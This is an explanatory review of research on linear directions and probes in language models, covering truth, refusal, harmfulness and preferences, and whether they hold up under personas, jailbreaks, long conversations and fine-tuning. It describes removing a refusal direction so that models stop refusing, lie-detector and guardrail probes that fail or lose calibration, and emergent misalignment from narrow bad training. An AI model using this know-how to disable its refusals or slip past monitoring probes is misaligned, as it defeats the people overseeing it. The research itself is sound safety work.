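# Do internal features found under neutral prompts keep their meaning under personas, jailbreaks, long contexts and fine-tuning?

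## How directions are found, and why the prompts used to find them matter

A large language model turns text into lists of numbers, transforms those lists in stages, and converts the last of them into a prediction of the text that comes next. Interpretability researchers, who study what happens in between, have found that a concept such as truth or harmfulness often corresponds to a *direction*, a fixed vector in the space of the model's internal states. States lie further along the direction when the concept is present. Measuring how far along it a state lies takes almost no computation, which makes directions attractive for detecting lies or dangerous requests. Adding a direction to the model's internal states, or subtracting it, can change what the model does.

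Researchers found most of the best-known directions using *neutral prompts*, which are short and have no assigned character, pressure or long history. But people usually want to rely on these directions in other situations. The model may be playing a villain or be two hundred messages into a conversation. A customer may have retrained it, or a user may have sent it a *jailbreak*, a prompt written to make it comply with a request it would normally refuse. Whether a direction keeps its meaning in these situations depends partly on how researchers found it.

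### From text to the residual stream

A model first splits text into *tokens*, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks, and gives each token a vector. The vector then passes through a stack of layers. In each layer an attention component adds information from the token itself and from earlier tokens, and a second component, the MLP (multilayer perceptron), adds the result of a computation on that one token. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, write this as

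$$\tilde{x}_i^{(l)} = x_i^{(l)} + \mathrm{Attn}^{(l)}(x_{1:i}^{(l)}), \qquad x_i^{(l+1)} = \tilde{x}_i^{(l)} + \mathrm{MLP}^{(l)}(\tilde{x}_i^{(l)}),$$

where $x_i^{(l)}$ is the vector of token $i$ at the start of layer $l$. The running total is the *residual stream*. In Llama 3 8B, a mid-sized open model from Meta, it holds 4,096 numbers per token and passes through 32 layers.

Because attention only reaches backwards, a token's vector can carry information about everything before it but nothing after it. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (Bao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives this as the reason for reading the state at the final token of an input.

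In a chat model "the final token" is ambiguous, because the user's words are not the whole input. The software wraps them in a *chat template*, a fixed set of formatting tokens that mark who is speaking. Here is the request "How do magnets work?" in the format of the Qwen chat models, on the assumption that each word is one token:

| Part of the input | Tokens in order | Position to note |
|---|---|---|
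| Template | a marker that opens a turn; the word "user"; a line break | |
| Request | How; do; magnets; work; ? | The question mark is the *request's last token* |
| Template | a marker that closes the turn; a line break; a marker that opens a turn; the word "assistant"; a line break | The final line break is the *template's last token* |

Both positions come after the whole request, and only five formatting tokens separate them. But at the second position the model is about to produce the first word of its answer, so its state there is more closely related to what the answer will be.

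### Fitting a direction

The usual recipe starts with two sets of prompts, $P$ with the concept and $N$ without it. The researcher runs the model on all of them, records the residual stream at one layer and one token position, and subtracts one average from the other:

$$r = \frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{t \in P} x(t) \; - \; \frac{1}{|N|}\sum_{t \in N} x(t).$$

This is the *difference of means*. It needs no optimisation, and a few dozen prompts on each side can be enough.

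The main alternative is to train a *probe*, a small classifier that reads a concept from the internal state. The most common kind, logistic regression, looks for weights $w$ and an offset $b$ such that $\sigma(w^\top x + b)$ matches the labels, where $\sigma$ maps any number to the range from 0 to 1. The weight vector $w$ is also a direction, but it often differs from the difference of means. Marks and Tegmark (2023) explain why in *The Geometry of Truth*. Suppose the model encodes truth along one direction and an unrelated feature along another, and the two are not at right angles. A measurement along the truth direction then also picks up some of the unrelated feature. Logistic regression tilts its weights to cancel this interference, which makes it a good classifier but turns $w$ away from the direction the model uses for truth. The difference of means does not tilt, because a feature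 that varies independently of truth averages out. Marks and Tegmark get the tilted version when they want it by multiplying the difference of means by the inverse of the data's covariance matrix. A probe can therefore be highly accurate without having found the right direction for changing the model's behavior. The tilt also depends on the mix of features in the training data, so it may not suit a setting where that mix is different.

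*Sparse autoencoders* (SAEs) start without a concept. An SAE is a network that learns to rebuild the residual stream from a small number of active parts, chosen from a dictionary of many thousands:

$$x \approx b + \sum_j f_j(x)\, d_j, \quad \text{with most } f_j(x) = 0.$$

Each $d_j$ is a direction, or *SAE feature*, and $f_j(x)$ is its strength on a given token. Training uses no labels. A person or another model names each feature afterwards by looking at the passages on which it is strong. The choice of text therefore affects both the fit and the naming. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, point out that the method assumes a feature's meaning stays constant over a context.

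### Reading, adding and removing

Let $\hat{r} = r/\lVert r \rVert$ be the direction scaled to length one. Three operations cover most of its uses.

$$\text{projection: } s = \hat{r}^\top x \qquad \text{addition: } x' = x + \alpha \hat{r} \qquad \text{removal: } x' = x - (\hat{r}^\top x)\,\hat{r}$$

Projection gives a score, and a monitor raises an alarm when the score passes a threshold. Addition, the basic form of *steering*, pushes the state along the direction with strength $\alpha$, or against it if $\alpha$ is negative. Removal deletes the state's component along the direction and leaves the rest unchanged. If the state were the pair (3, 4) and the direction were (1, 0), projection would give 3, addition with strength 2 would give (5, 4), and removal would give (0, 4).

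Arditi and colleagues add the unscaled vector $r$ at every token, but only at the layer it came from. They remove $\hat{r}$ at every token and every layer, so that no later component can write it back. They also make the removal permanent by editing each weight matrix that writes to the residual stream so that its output has no component along $\hat{r}$.

A projection score is only as informative as its link to the concept, which researchers establish on the prompts they happen to have. Steering tests the stronger claim that the direction affects behaviour, but only on the prompts researchers tried.

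### Where the best-known directions came from

The search for a *truth direction*, one that separates true from false statements, began with an attempt to do without labels. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, wanted to find what a model knows even when its output is false and no human can check it. They took yes/no questions from ten standard datasets and completed each one twice, once with "Yes" ($x^+$) and once with "No" ($x^-$). One completion of each pair must be true and the other false. Their method, contrast-consistent search, fits a probe $p$ that minimises the sum of two penalties:

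$$\big[p(x^+) - (1 - p(x^-))\big]^2 \quad \text{and} \quad \min\{p(x^+),\, p(x^-)\}^2.$$

The first is small when the two probabilities add up to one. The second rules out the trivial solution in which both are always one half.

Any property that one completion has and the other lacks will satisfy both penalties, whether or not that property is truth. The most obvious such property is the final word, "Yes" or "No". Burns and colleagues therefore subtract the average "Yes" state from all the "Yes" states and the average "No" state from all the "No" states before fitting, which removes the constant effect of the wording. This addresses the one alternative to truth that they could identify in advance. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) cites 2023 work by Farquhar and colleagues for the point that the next most prominent property may not be knowledge either.

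Marks and Tegmark returned to using labels and made the text as plain as they could. Their sentences filled fixed templates: a city is in a country, a Spanish word means an English one, one number is larger than another. Each sentence was given to the model alone, with no question or examples before it. They read the model's internal state at the closing punctuation mark because, at the last word, the largest differences between states sometimes reflected the word, with all sentences ending in "China" in one cluster whether true or false. They also built a set of non-factual texts with likely and unlikely endings, to check that a supposed truth direction did not only measure how predictable the text was.

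Honesty is something a speaker does, so finding a direction for it needed a different kind of contrast. In *Representation Engineering*, Zou, Phan and colleagues (2023) used the instruction "Pretend you're an honest person making statements about the world" and a second version with "a dishonest person". The same true statement, cut off at various points, follows both versions as the assistant's reply. They subtract the paired states and take the main axis of variation among the differences. Among the early directions, only this one uses a prompt that assigns a character, and it does so in a single line. Because the reply is identical on both sides, the contrast is between two instructions, and the model doesn't lie under either one.

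In 2024, Arditi and colleagues found a *refusal direction* in each of 13 open chat models. They contrasted 128 harmful instructions, such as a request for a guide to cheating in online exams, with 128 harmless ones from Alpaca, a public collection of everyday tasks such as describing two benefits of going to college. All were direct requests to chat models. They computed a difference of means at every layer and at every template token after the request, then chose one vector by its effects on a further 32 prompts of each kind. The vector had to stop refusals when removed, cause them when added, and otherwise leave the model's predictions on harmless prompts nearly unchanged. To test the vectors quickly, they scored refusal by the first token of the reply. For Llama 3, they used the probability that the reply opened with "I", as in "I cannot".

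The best position varied by model. In nine of the 13 models it was the template's last token, but in both Llama 3 models it was the marker that closes the user's turn, immediately after the request. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) applies the same method to newer Qwen and Llama models, reading one at the last token and the other at the fifth from the end. However, it sorts the prompts by whether the model refused them, rather than by whether they were harmful, as Arditi and colleagues did. Both papers call the result the refusal direction.

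*LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) challenged the common assumption that the refusal direction represents harmfulness. It identified a separate *harmfulness direction*, the difference between the centres of the harmful and harmless groups at the request's last token, before the template begins.

### The default assistant and other characters

Most work on chat models uses prompts that don't specify a speaker, and the model answers in its usual manner. That manner comes from training. A base model, which has had only its initial training, continues any text in whatever voice the text suggests. *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) describes a chat system built on such a model as playing a part. An opening description and some sample dialogue set up a character, and the model produces what that character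 would plausibly say next. Companies then use prompting and further training to make the character friendly, helpful and polite. *The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) similarly describes current models as learning, after their initial training, to play one particular character, the AI assistant.

This character is the *default assistant*, the one a chat model plays when nobody requests another. A *persona* is any character the model speaks as, whether that character comes from a prompt, a conversation or training. On the role-play view, the model is no more bound to the default than to any other character. Shanahan and colleagues stress that the conversation adds to the opening description and can overwrite it, so a user may unintentionally lead the model to play a quite different character. They also compare the model to an improviser who keeps open a range of characters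 that fit the dialogue so far. In *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?*, Mahadik and Skapars (2026) apply this idea to internal states, saying that the model infers what sort of agent is speaking and that this inference shapes everything it then produces.

Burns and colleagues suppose that a model has knowledge that stays the same while its statements vary. If so, a good truth direction should give the same readings whichever character the model plays. Shanahan and colleagues hold that there is no true voice behind the characters, and that it makes little sense to credit the system with literal beliefs, although a character can have them. If they are right, a truth direction might instead track the character's opinions. They don't claim that it would, since they take no position on whether the network explicitly represents characters. Only experiments on internal states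 can settle which of these a truth direction does.

### What else differed between the prompts

Much of this research assumes that a state is roughly a sum of concept directions $v_k$, each present in some amount $c_k$. Under that assumption the difference of means is

$$r = \sum_k \left(\bar{c}_k^{\,P} - \bar{c}_k^{\,N}\right) v_k,$$

where the bars denote averages over each set of prompts. Every concept whose average amount differs between the sets enters $r$, in proportion to the difference. The label the researcher had in mind has no privileged place in the sum.

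A direction found by contrasting two sets of prompts can pick up unintended differences between them. Some are superficial, such as words like "hacking" and "virus" in harmful requests. The forum post *harmfulness directions in olmo* warns that a direction can rely on such cues of wording or structure instead of meaning. Other differences are more closely related to the concept. Arditi and colleagues discarded from their validation and test prompts any harmful request the model seemed likely to answer and any harmless one it seemed likely to refuse. This made sense for finding a direction that controls refusal, but it also meant that harmfulness and refusal coincided in the prompts they used to choose the vector.

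Researchers can design a dataset to remove a confound they have noticed. For example, "Beijing is in China" is true and contains two closely associated names, but "Beijing is not in China" contains the same names and is false. Marks and Tegmark therefore train on statements together with their negations, so that the association between names does not predict truth. They concede that their uncontroversial statements cannot separate "true" from "commonly believed".

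The default assistant also produces correlations that are harder to notice. Subtraction removes the assistant's voice, which is present in every prompt, but leaves correlations that hold only because the default assistant is speaking. For this assistant, the true answer is also the answer it is supposed to give, and a harmful request is also one it is supposed to refuse. Lampinen and colleagues raise this worry about "factuality" directions, which may track the behaviour that counts as correct in the context and match the facts only because training rewarded factual answers. Marks and Tegmark had set the problem aside by defining truth to exclude cases of compliance, such as a model that says Paris is in Egypt because the user asked for a wrong answer.

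When a model playing a swindler is asked the same questions, the expected answer differs from the true one. If the two matched in every prompt used to fit the direction, the fitting data don't determine which of them the direction will follow.

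## What has to persist, and how to measure it

In a new context, a direction can keep working in one respect and fail in another. A monitor may still score every harmful request above every harmless one but flag far too many harmless requests. A truth direction may separate statements as cleanly as before, but according to what a character believes rather than what is true. Five things can persist or fail independently: the *ranking* of examples, the *threshold* that turns a score into a decision, the *angle* between the old direction and one fitted in the new context, the *effect of steering*, and the *concept* that the scores track.

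### Ranking and threshold

The usual measure of ranking is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a probe scores a random positive example above a random negative one. An AUROC of 1 is perfect, 0.5 is chance, and 0 means every positive example scores below every negative one. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so it barely changes when two well-separated classes move closer together, until they start to overlap.

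For this reason Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, also measure how far apart the classes are. Their *separation* $d'$ is the difference between the average scores $\mu_+$ and $\mu_-$ of the two classes, divided by the pooled standard deviation $s$. *Retention* compares the separation in the new context with that in the old:

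$$d' = \frac{\mu_+ - \mu_-}{s}, \qquad \text{retention} = \frac{d'_{\text{new}}}{d'_{\text{old}}}.$$

Lampinen and colleagues work with yes/no questions and use a *margin score*. Each question $q_i$ has a factual answer $a_i^+$ and a non-factual one $a_i^-$, and $\phi$ is the probe's raw score:

$$\text{margin} = \sum_i \big[\phi(q_i, a_i^+) - \phi(q_i, a_i^-)\big].$$

Anything that raises the scores of both answers to a question equally leaves the margin unchanged. A negative margin means that the non-factual answers now score higher overall. Unlike $d'$, the margin isn't adjusted for how widely the scores spread, so it also grows if the model's state vectors simply get longer.

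An invented example shows how these measures come apart. Suppose that in neutral prompts positive examples score 4 on average and negative ones 0, that both follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.5, and that the alarm threshold is 2. Three things might happen in a new context:

| Context | Positive mean | Negative mean | $d'$ | Retention | AUROC | Positives missed | Negatives flagged |
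|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral prompts | 4 | 0 | 8 | 1 | about 1 | about 0% | about 0% |
| Positives fall | 2 | 0 | 4 | 0.5 | 0.998 | 50% | about 0% |
| Both classes rise by 3 | 7 | 3 | 8 | 1 | about 1 | about 0% | 98% |
| Classes swap | 0 | 4 | −8 | −1 | about 0 | about 100% | about 100% |

When the positives' scores fall, AUROC drops by only 0.002, but the monitor misses half of the positives. When both classes' scores rise, even retention looks normal, but the monitor flags nearly everything. A new threshold fixes both problems. For example, with the positives at 2, a threshold of 1 cuts the misses to about 2% and flags about 2% of the negatives. After a swap, no threshold helps. The sign of the score has to be reversed, which requires knowing that the swap happened.

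Real models show similar failures. Cao and colleagues fitted harmfulness probes on chat models and then fine-tuned the models on ordinary data. In the models that became less likely to refuse, AUROC at the template's last token stayed at 0.981 or more, but the old threshold missed a median of 39% of harmful requests at that token. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, found the opposite error. They set a threshold to flag 1% of harmless prompts and then replaced the model with a later public version. Across 18 comparisons, no AUROC moved by more than 0.0058, but in the worst case false alarms rose from 1.01% to 15.12% of harmless prompts. Either an equal shift in all the scores or a change in their spread can produce this result.

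Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) note in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* that even formatting text with a chat template shifts a truth probe's raw output. They therefore rescale each probe so that false statements average 0 and true ones average 1, and report changes on that scale. This allows comparisons between contexts, but it also hides the shift that would make a fixed threshold unreliable.

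### The angle between old and new directions

Researchers often fit a direction again in the new context and compare it with the old one. The standard comparison is *cosine similarity*, which is 1 for two directions that coincide, 0 for two at right angles and −1 for opposites. *How are linear representations learned?* (2026) gives the geometric reason to care about it. Let $u_{\text{new}}$ be the vector from the negative average to the positive average in the new context, and let $\theta$ be its angle to the old direction $\hat{u}_{\text{old}}$, scaled to length one. The old direction then registers a gap between the classes of

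$$\hat{u}_{\text{old}}^\top u_{\text{new}} = \lVert u_{\text{new}} \rVert \cos\theta.$$

At right angles the gap disappears, and beyond a right angle it reverses.

This formula describes only averages. How well a probe separates the classes also depends on the spread of scores around those averages, so a direction can rotate a good deal with little harm. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, trained probes for unsafe requests on four base models and applied them unchanged to models that companies had developed from those bases. The direction from safe to unsafe prompts rotated by 17° to 35°, while AUROC changed by −0.011 to +0.027. In one group of these models, rotation alone would have left 82% to 86% of the class separation, but the probes kept 88% to 98%.

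The angle itself depends on the units. Doubling the scale of one coordinate changes the angle between two vectors, so Tsatsos divides both models' states by the same set of standard deviations before comparing them. Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, go further and weight the cosine by $\Sigma$, the covariance of the test data:

$$\cos_\Sigma(w_A, w_B) = \frac{w_A^\top \Sigma\, w_B}{\sqrt{w_A^\top \Sigma\, w_A}\,\sqrt{w_B^\top \Sigma\, w_B}}.$$

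Ying and colleagues' main model represents each token with 8,192 numbers, but the states in their data vary along fewer than 100 effective dimensions. Differences between two probes in the thousands of remaining dimensions can lower their plain cosine while barely changing their scores. When Ying and colleagues moved truth probes between datasets, the weighted cosine explained 98% of the variation in AUROC, and the plain cosine explained 56%.

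The angle between the old and refitted directions can be large even if the model hasn't changed. Ying and colleagues extracted several perpendicular directions, each of which separated true from false statements in all their domains. Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, likewise report several perpendicular probes that track a model's preferences. Refitting may therefore produce a different direction while the old one could still work.

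A small angle between two vectors doesn't guarantee that steering will transfer, either. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) tested whether function vectors taken from one prompt format worked in another. Function vectors make a model perform a task when added to its state. In one Llama model, 4,616 pairs of vectors had a cosine above 0.80 but a transfer accuracy below 40%. Once the analysis controlled for the task, the cosine explained almost none of the variation in transfer success.

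### The effect of steering

The basic measure of steering is the change in behaviour per unit of strength. Gilg and colleagues had Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, choose between two tasks. They added a preference direction to the tokens of one task and subtracted it from those of the other. They expressed strength as a fraction of the average length of the residual-stream vectors, because the same absolute strength can be large for one model and negligible for another. As the strength rose from −0.06 to +0.06, the chance that the model chose the steered task rose from about 1% to about 99%, an average of roughly 8 percentage points per 0.01.

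A strong enough push in any direction will disturb the model, so a large effect may say little about the concept. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, deal with this by comparing directions at a fixed side effect. They steer the model on a set $N$ of neutral sentences and measure how much its next-token predictions change from the original $p_0$ to the steered $p_T$:

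$$K = \frac{1}{|N|}\sum_{x \in N} \mathrm{KL}\big(p_0(\cdot \mid x)\,\Vert\, p_T(\cdot \mid x)\big).$$

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is zero when the two sets of predictions are identical. They adjust the strength for each direction until this divergence reaches the same small value before comparing effects on truthfulness or sentiment.

They used this method to test a continuous range of directions, from one that corrects fully for the spread within each class to the plain difference of means. In 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept, the direction that read the concept best differed from the one that steered it best. The best steering directions tended to be nearer the difference of means. Ying and colleagues found a similar gap between reading and steering for truth. Their most general direction read truth well in every domain, but steering along it slightly reduced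 the model's preference for correct answers.

If the best direction for reading a feature can differ from the best direction for steering it within one context, then accurate reading in a new context doesn't show that steering will work there. Lampinen and colleagues found that steering Gemma along one direction moved its answers towards "yes" when nothing came before the question. After a long role-play about chakras, the same steering moved its answers towards "no". After a conversation about consciousness, it worked much as it did with no preceding text.

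### Frozen and refit probes

A *frozen probe* keeps its old weights, offset and input scaling in the new context. A *refit probe* has the same form, but the researcher trains it again on labelled examples from that context.

The frozen probe shows what an existing monitor would report. If it fails, the model may have lost the distinction between the classes or may now encode it differently. A refit probe can show which, because if it separates the classes again, the information is still there.

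But refitting hides changes that matter to anyone using the old direction. In the last row of the invented example, the scores have reversed. A refit probe would learn the reversed scores and reach an AUROC near 1, the same as on neutral prompts, whereas the frozen probe's AUROC near 0 shows the reversal.

Using both frozen and refit probes gives the most information. In the fine-tuned models whose refusals weakened, Cao and colleagues measured a median retention of 0.38 at the template's last token with frozen probes and 0.67 with refit ones. Refitting the linear probes recovered the part of the loss that came from a rearrangement of the representation, but not the rest.

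Sturgeon and colleagues keep the original probe when a persona comes from a prompt, because the weights are the same, and refit it when the persona comes from training. In one Llama model, the old and new truth probes had a cosine similarity of only about 0.58 after training that caused *emergent misalignment*, broad bad behaviour learned from a narrow set of bad examples. The original probe showed a shift at least as large as the refitted one did, so their conclusion in that case did not depend on refitting. Their rule for prompts is less secure, because the context also alters the internal states, and the direction may change even when the weights don't.

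### Layer and token position

A direction's definition includes the layer and the kind of token it comes from. If a state from one layer is projected onto a direction from an earlier one, the score may not mean the same thing, because the layers in between have added to the state. The projection can still be computed, since every layer's residual stream has the same number of dimensions. The best layer also depends on the use. In Gemma, Gilg and colleagues' preference direction generalised best as a probe at layer 32 and steered most strongly at layer 23.

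Token position matters at least as much. Cao and colleagues read harmfulness at the request's last token and again at the template's last token. After fine-tuning, the reading at the request was intact even in models where the reading at the template had shrunk. To learn whether the shrinkage was specific to harmfulness, they also froze a probe for an irrelevant property, whether a request was longer than the median for its class. This probe's median retention was 0.99 at the request's last token. At the template's last token, it was 0.72 in models that had kept refusing and 0.58 in those that had not. Fine-tuning therefore changes states at that position in general, and without the length probe one might have thought the whole drop was specific to harmfulness.

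The token position where a feature was found may not have an obvious equivalent in a new context. If someone adds a paragraph after a harmful request, the last token of the user's text no longer marks the end of the harmful part. A long conversation has dozens of template tokens to choose from. A feature might therefore fail to transfer because of the token chosen, so a fair test includes more than one.

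### Construct validity

All the measures so far assume that a direction represents the concept it is named after. In psychological testing, a measurement has *construct validity* if it captures the concept it is meant to measure. A maths exam full of long word problems, for example, partly measures reading. Lampinen and colleagues apply the term to directions and connect it with earlier work on "interpretability illusions", which are explanations of a model that hold on the data used to find them but fail on other data.

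The phrase comes from Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*. They looked for the meaning of individual neurons in BERT, an early language model from Google, by collecting the sentences that activated each neuron most. For neuron 221, the top questions from Quora suggested that it stood for the meaning of songs. Its top sentences from Wikipedia described historical events with dates, and those from novels described characters taking documents or other objects out of bags and pockets. Across four collections of text, the average neuron showed 2.5 distinct patterns, and directions chosen at random looked just as meaningful as neurons.

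Their explanation is that each collection occupies its own region of BERT's internal space, where neighbouring sentences tend to be similar anyway. The highest-scoring sentences in each region therefore share some theme. They distinguish a *global* concept direction, along which a concept increases from any starting point, from a *dataset-level* one, which has meaning only in the region one dataset occupies. A direction found with neutral prompts could be either, and testing it on more neutral prompts won't show which.

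Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023) tested whole explanations in a similar way in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*. They trained small models to match brackets, then simplified the vectors that determine which tokens the model attends to. Four dimensions were enough to reproduce nearly all the model's predictions on bracket patterns from its training. On new patterns, the full model stayed almost perfect, but the simplified version's predictions diverged considerably from it. A different simplification, which let each token attend to only one other, did slightly better than the full model on deeply nested brackets. A direction simplifies more than either of these because it reduces thousands of numbers to one.

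In language models the illusion can arise within a single conversation. Lampinen and colleagues fitted a "factuality" direction on questions without prior context, then told Gemma that it was "opposite day" and showed it a few wrong answers. On new questions, false answers scored higher along that direction than true ones. This fits their worry that such directions follow the expected answer. For later experiments they added opposite-day examples to the data used to fit the direction, so that the expected answer no longer predicted the label.

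von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, turn such suspicions into tests. They build datasets in which truth and a rival concept point in opposite directions. In one, the model must put its answer to 7 + 6 in square brackets, and the choices are a correct answer in round brackets and a wrong one in square brackets. A truth probe should prefer the correct answer, and a probe for obeying instructions should prefer the wrong one. In another, earlier examples reward false answers, which makes a false answer the more likely continuation. A probe trained on plain true and false statements in Llama 3.3 70B scored an AUROC of 1.000 on the likelihood test and 0.105 on the instruction test. The second figure is far enough below 0.5 to show that the probe was following obedience, or something close to it.

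Passing such tests rules out only the alternative explanations that someone has thought of. On Gemma 4 31B, one probe was nearly perfect on all three of von Klinski and colleagues' tests, but its AUROC was 0.171 when true and false answers both followed a persona prompt.

### Concepts that depend on the speaker

The hardest rival to rule out is the speaker's own point of view. What a speaker believes or wants is *speaker-relative*, so a direction for it should give a different reading when the model plays someone else. What is true is *speaker-independent*, and its direction should not. For the default assistant the two nearly always agree. Here is what each should do when the model plays a flat-earther:

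| Statement | Default assistant, both directions | Flat-earther, "what is true" | Flat-earther, "what the speaker holds true" |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Earth is round | high | high | low |
| The Earth is flat | low | low | high |
| Paris is in France | high | high | high |

Whether a flip counts as a success or a failure therefore depends on what the direction is meant to track. Gilg and colleagues treat a flip of their preference direction under an evil persona as evidence that it tracks what the current character wants. A lie detector that flipped this way would be useless for catching the character's falsehoods. AUROC alone can't distinguish the two cases, because if a character disagrees with the facts on every test question, an AUROC of 0 for truth is also an AUROC of 1 for the character's beliefs. The last row of the table provides a check, because a flat-earther still agrees with the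 facts about where Paris is. If that reading flips too, the direction is tracking neither truth nor the character's beliefs.

Refitting the probe doesn't help here, because a probe trained on the first two statements under the flat-earther prompt could succeed either by detecting truth or by detecting the character's belief and reversing it.

Anyone building a lie detector also has to decide whose beliefs count. Von Klinski and colleagues use the model's *default belief*, meaning what the default assistant consistently says is true when it has no incentive to say otherwise. A statement that contradicts this belief counts as a lie even if the character sincerely believes it. They justify this on safety grounds, since the user receives the same false information either way. To establish the default belief, they ask the assistant each question five times, and they discard questions on which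 it disagrees with the facts. Default belief and truth therefore coincide on every question they keep, so their tests can't distinguish the two.

Von Klinski and colleagues' third test is designed to separate belief from obedience. The prompt describes a character, Nora, who privately believes that 7 × 6 = 13, and states that she may or may not say so. Nora's belief is false, but the model has no instruction to express it.

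Sturgeon and colleagues avoid the conflict between labels by using only statements now known to be false in their main comparison. When the model plays Darwin, half of the statements are claims he would probably have accepted, such as that an invisible aether carries light, and half are claims on similar topics that he would have rejected. A direction that tracks truth should score both halves equally low, while one that tracks the speaker's beliefs should score the first half higher.

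A fitted direction can mix both concepts, so the result can fall in between. Suppose truth contributed 3 of the gap of 4 in the invented example, and the speaker's belief contributed 1. When the model plays someone who believes the opposite, the gap becomes 3 − 1 = 2. Retention falls to 0.5, even though the model represents the truth as strongly as before.

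## Testing a truth direction under an assigned persona

Two studies from 2026 applied truth probes to models playing characters with false beliefs. In June, Sturgeon and colleagues concluded that role-play changes what a model says but mostly leaves its internal representation of truth unchanged. In September, von Klinski and colleagues concluded that many existing truth and lie probes fail during such role-play. These claims are compatible, because a model playing a flat-earther may still encode that the Earth is round while a particular probe misreads that encoding.

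### Historical characters and their mistakes

An invented character's beliefs are hard to determine, so Sturgeon and colleagues used people from the past, whose mistaken beliefs are on record. Ten of their 15 main personas are historical figures, including Darwin, Marie Curie, Machiavelli and Nixon. The other five are types of people, such as a Victorian spiritualist and a 1930s radio engineer.

For each persona, Anthropic's model Claude wrote 120 false statements that the person would have accepted (*era-believed*) and 120 on similar topics that the person would have rejected (*era-false*). For Darwin, the statement that the aether exists is era-believed, and the statement that the Sun orbits the Earth is era-false. Other lists contained true statements, such as that species evolve by natural selection, which Darwin would have accepted, and that continents drift, which he would not have.

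The researchers gave models these characters in four ways:

- A *system prompt*, a standing instruction that comes before the conversation, described the person's identity, era, manner and limits of knowledge.
- In-context examples put up to 32 questions and first-person answers about the person's life before the test, without giving a name.
- Persona fine-tuning trained the model on 300 answers in the person's voice.
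- *Character training* started from a short written account of the person's voice and worldview. It trained the model to prefer replies that fitted this account over its own out-of-character replies, and then trained it on self-descriptions in character.

For comparison, they also produced emergent misalignment by training models on bad medical advice.

Llama 3.3 70B answered questions about its identity in character every time with the system prompt and 98.4% of the time after persona fine-tuning, but only 50.4% of the time even with 32 in-context examples. The in-context rate was 80–100% for some famous people and 0% for some obscure ones, so the in-context averages include characters the model had not adopted.

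The truth probe was a logistic regression fitted to Marks and Tegmark's statements as plain text. To use it under a persona, Sturgeon and colleagues put each test statement in the user's turn and read the model's state at the statement's last token. The system prompt lowered the raw scores of every kind of statement. At layer 30 of Llama, it lowered them by 1.88 for era-false statements but only 0.91 for era-believed ones, a difference the researchers call a *protection gap*. At layer 56, the gap was 0.86 under the system prompt, and it was positive for all 15 personas.

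A general fall in scores would make a fixed threshold unreliable. The protection gap matters more for interpreting the direction, because it shows that the direction responds somewhat to what the character believes. That response was too weak to move the character's mistaken beliefs to the true side, and they still scored close to the era-false statements.

On Llama at layer 30, only part of the gap depended on the particular character. In-context facts from the assigned persona's life produced a gap of 0.88, compared with 0.67 for facts from the other personas' lives and about 0.35 for neutral encyclopedia facts. Much of the effect may come from having any biographical material in the context. On Qwen 3 8B, only facts about the assigned persona produced a positive gap.

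### What training adds to a prompt

For the trained models, Sturgeon and colleagues used refitted probes and their rescaled scores, on which false statements average 0 and true ones 1. These are the main figures for Llama 3.3 70B:

| Training | Reported shift towards "true" | What the shift measures | Cosine of original and refitted probes, layer 56 | False claims defended when challenged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
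| Persona fine-tuning | +0.05 | Rise of era-believed statements | 0.82 | 14.2% |
| Character training | +0.124 | Rise of era-believed statements beyond that of era-false ones, layer 30 | 0.40 | 62.3% |
| Emergent misalignment | +0.28 | Average rise of the two most affected of 13 categories of false statement, layer 56 | 0.58 | 56% |

Sturgeon and colleagues interpret the shifts as a spectrum, from a model that only plays a part to one whose view of the world has changed. But the three numbers measure different things, and the gap between the last two depends on which layer and categories are used. At layer 56, the figure for character training rises to +0.201. The +0.28 for emergent misalignment is the average of two categories, denial of historical atrocities (+0.29) and praise for the people who committed them (+0.27). The average over all 13 categories is about +0.11.

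The emergent misalignment shifts were still selective. The training data was medical advice, yet the largest shifts concerned history, and false statements about plain facts moved by only 0.01. A fairer comparison used the same recipe and 7,049 training examples for each model, and the shift was +0.44 for emergent misalignment and +0.17 for a fine-tuned Ada Lovelace. This shows that emergent misalignment has a stronger effect than ordinary persona fine-tuning, but the comparison did not include the full character-training method.

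The angles between probes don't follow the same order as the shifts. At layer 56, character training, supposedly the intermediate case, rotates the truth direction the most. The cosine with the original direction is 0.58 after emergent misalignment and 0.82 after persona fine-tuning. Sturgeon and colleagues suggest that persona fine-tuning points the model at a character it already contains, whereas emergent misalignment changes its worldview. They stress that persona fine-tuning left the direction almost unchanged, with a cosine of about 0.97, but that figure comes from layer 30, while the 0.58 comes from layer 56.

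After character training, the measured shift also depended heavily on how the probe was calibrated. With the refitted probe, the era-believed statements gained 0.201 on the era-false ones at layer 56. With the original probe and its original scale, they gained only 0.04. When the researchers kept the original direction but reset the 0 and 1 points using the trained model's own true and false statements, the gain was 0.39, so the shift does lie along the original direction. But the gap between 0.04 and 0.39 suggests that training moved true and false statements much closer together along that direction, which would be a problem for a monitor that still used it.

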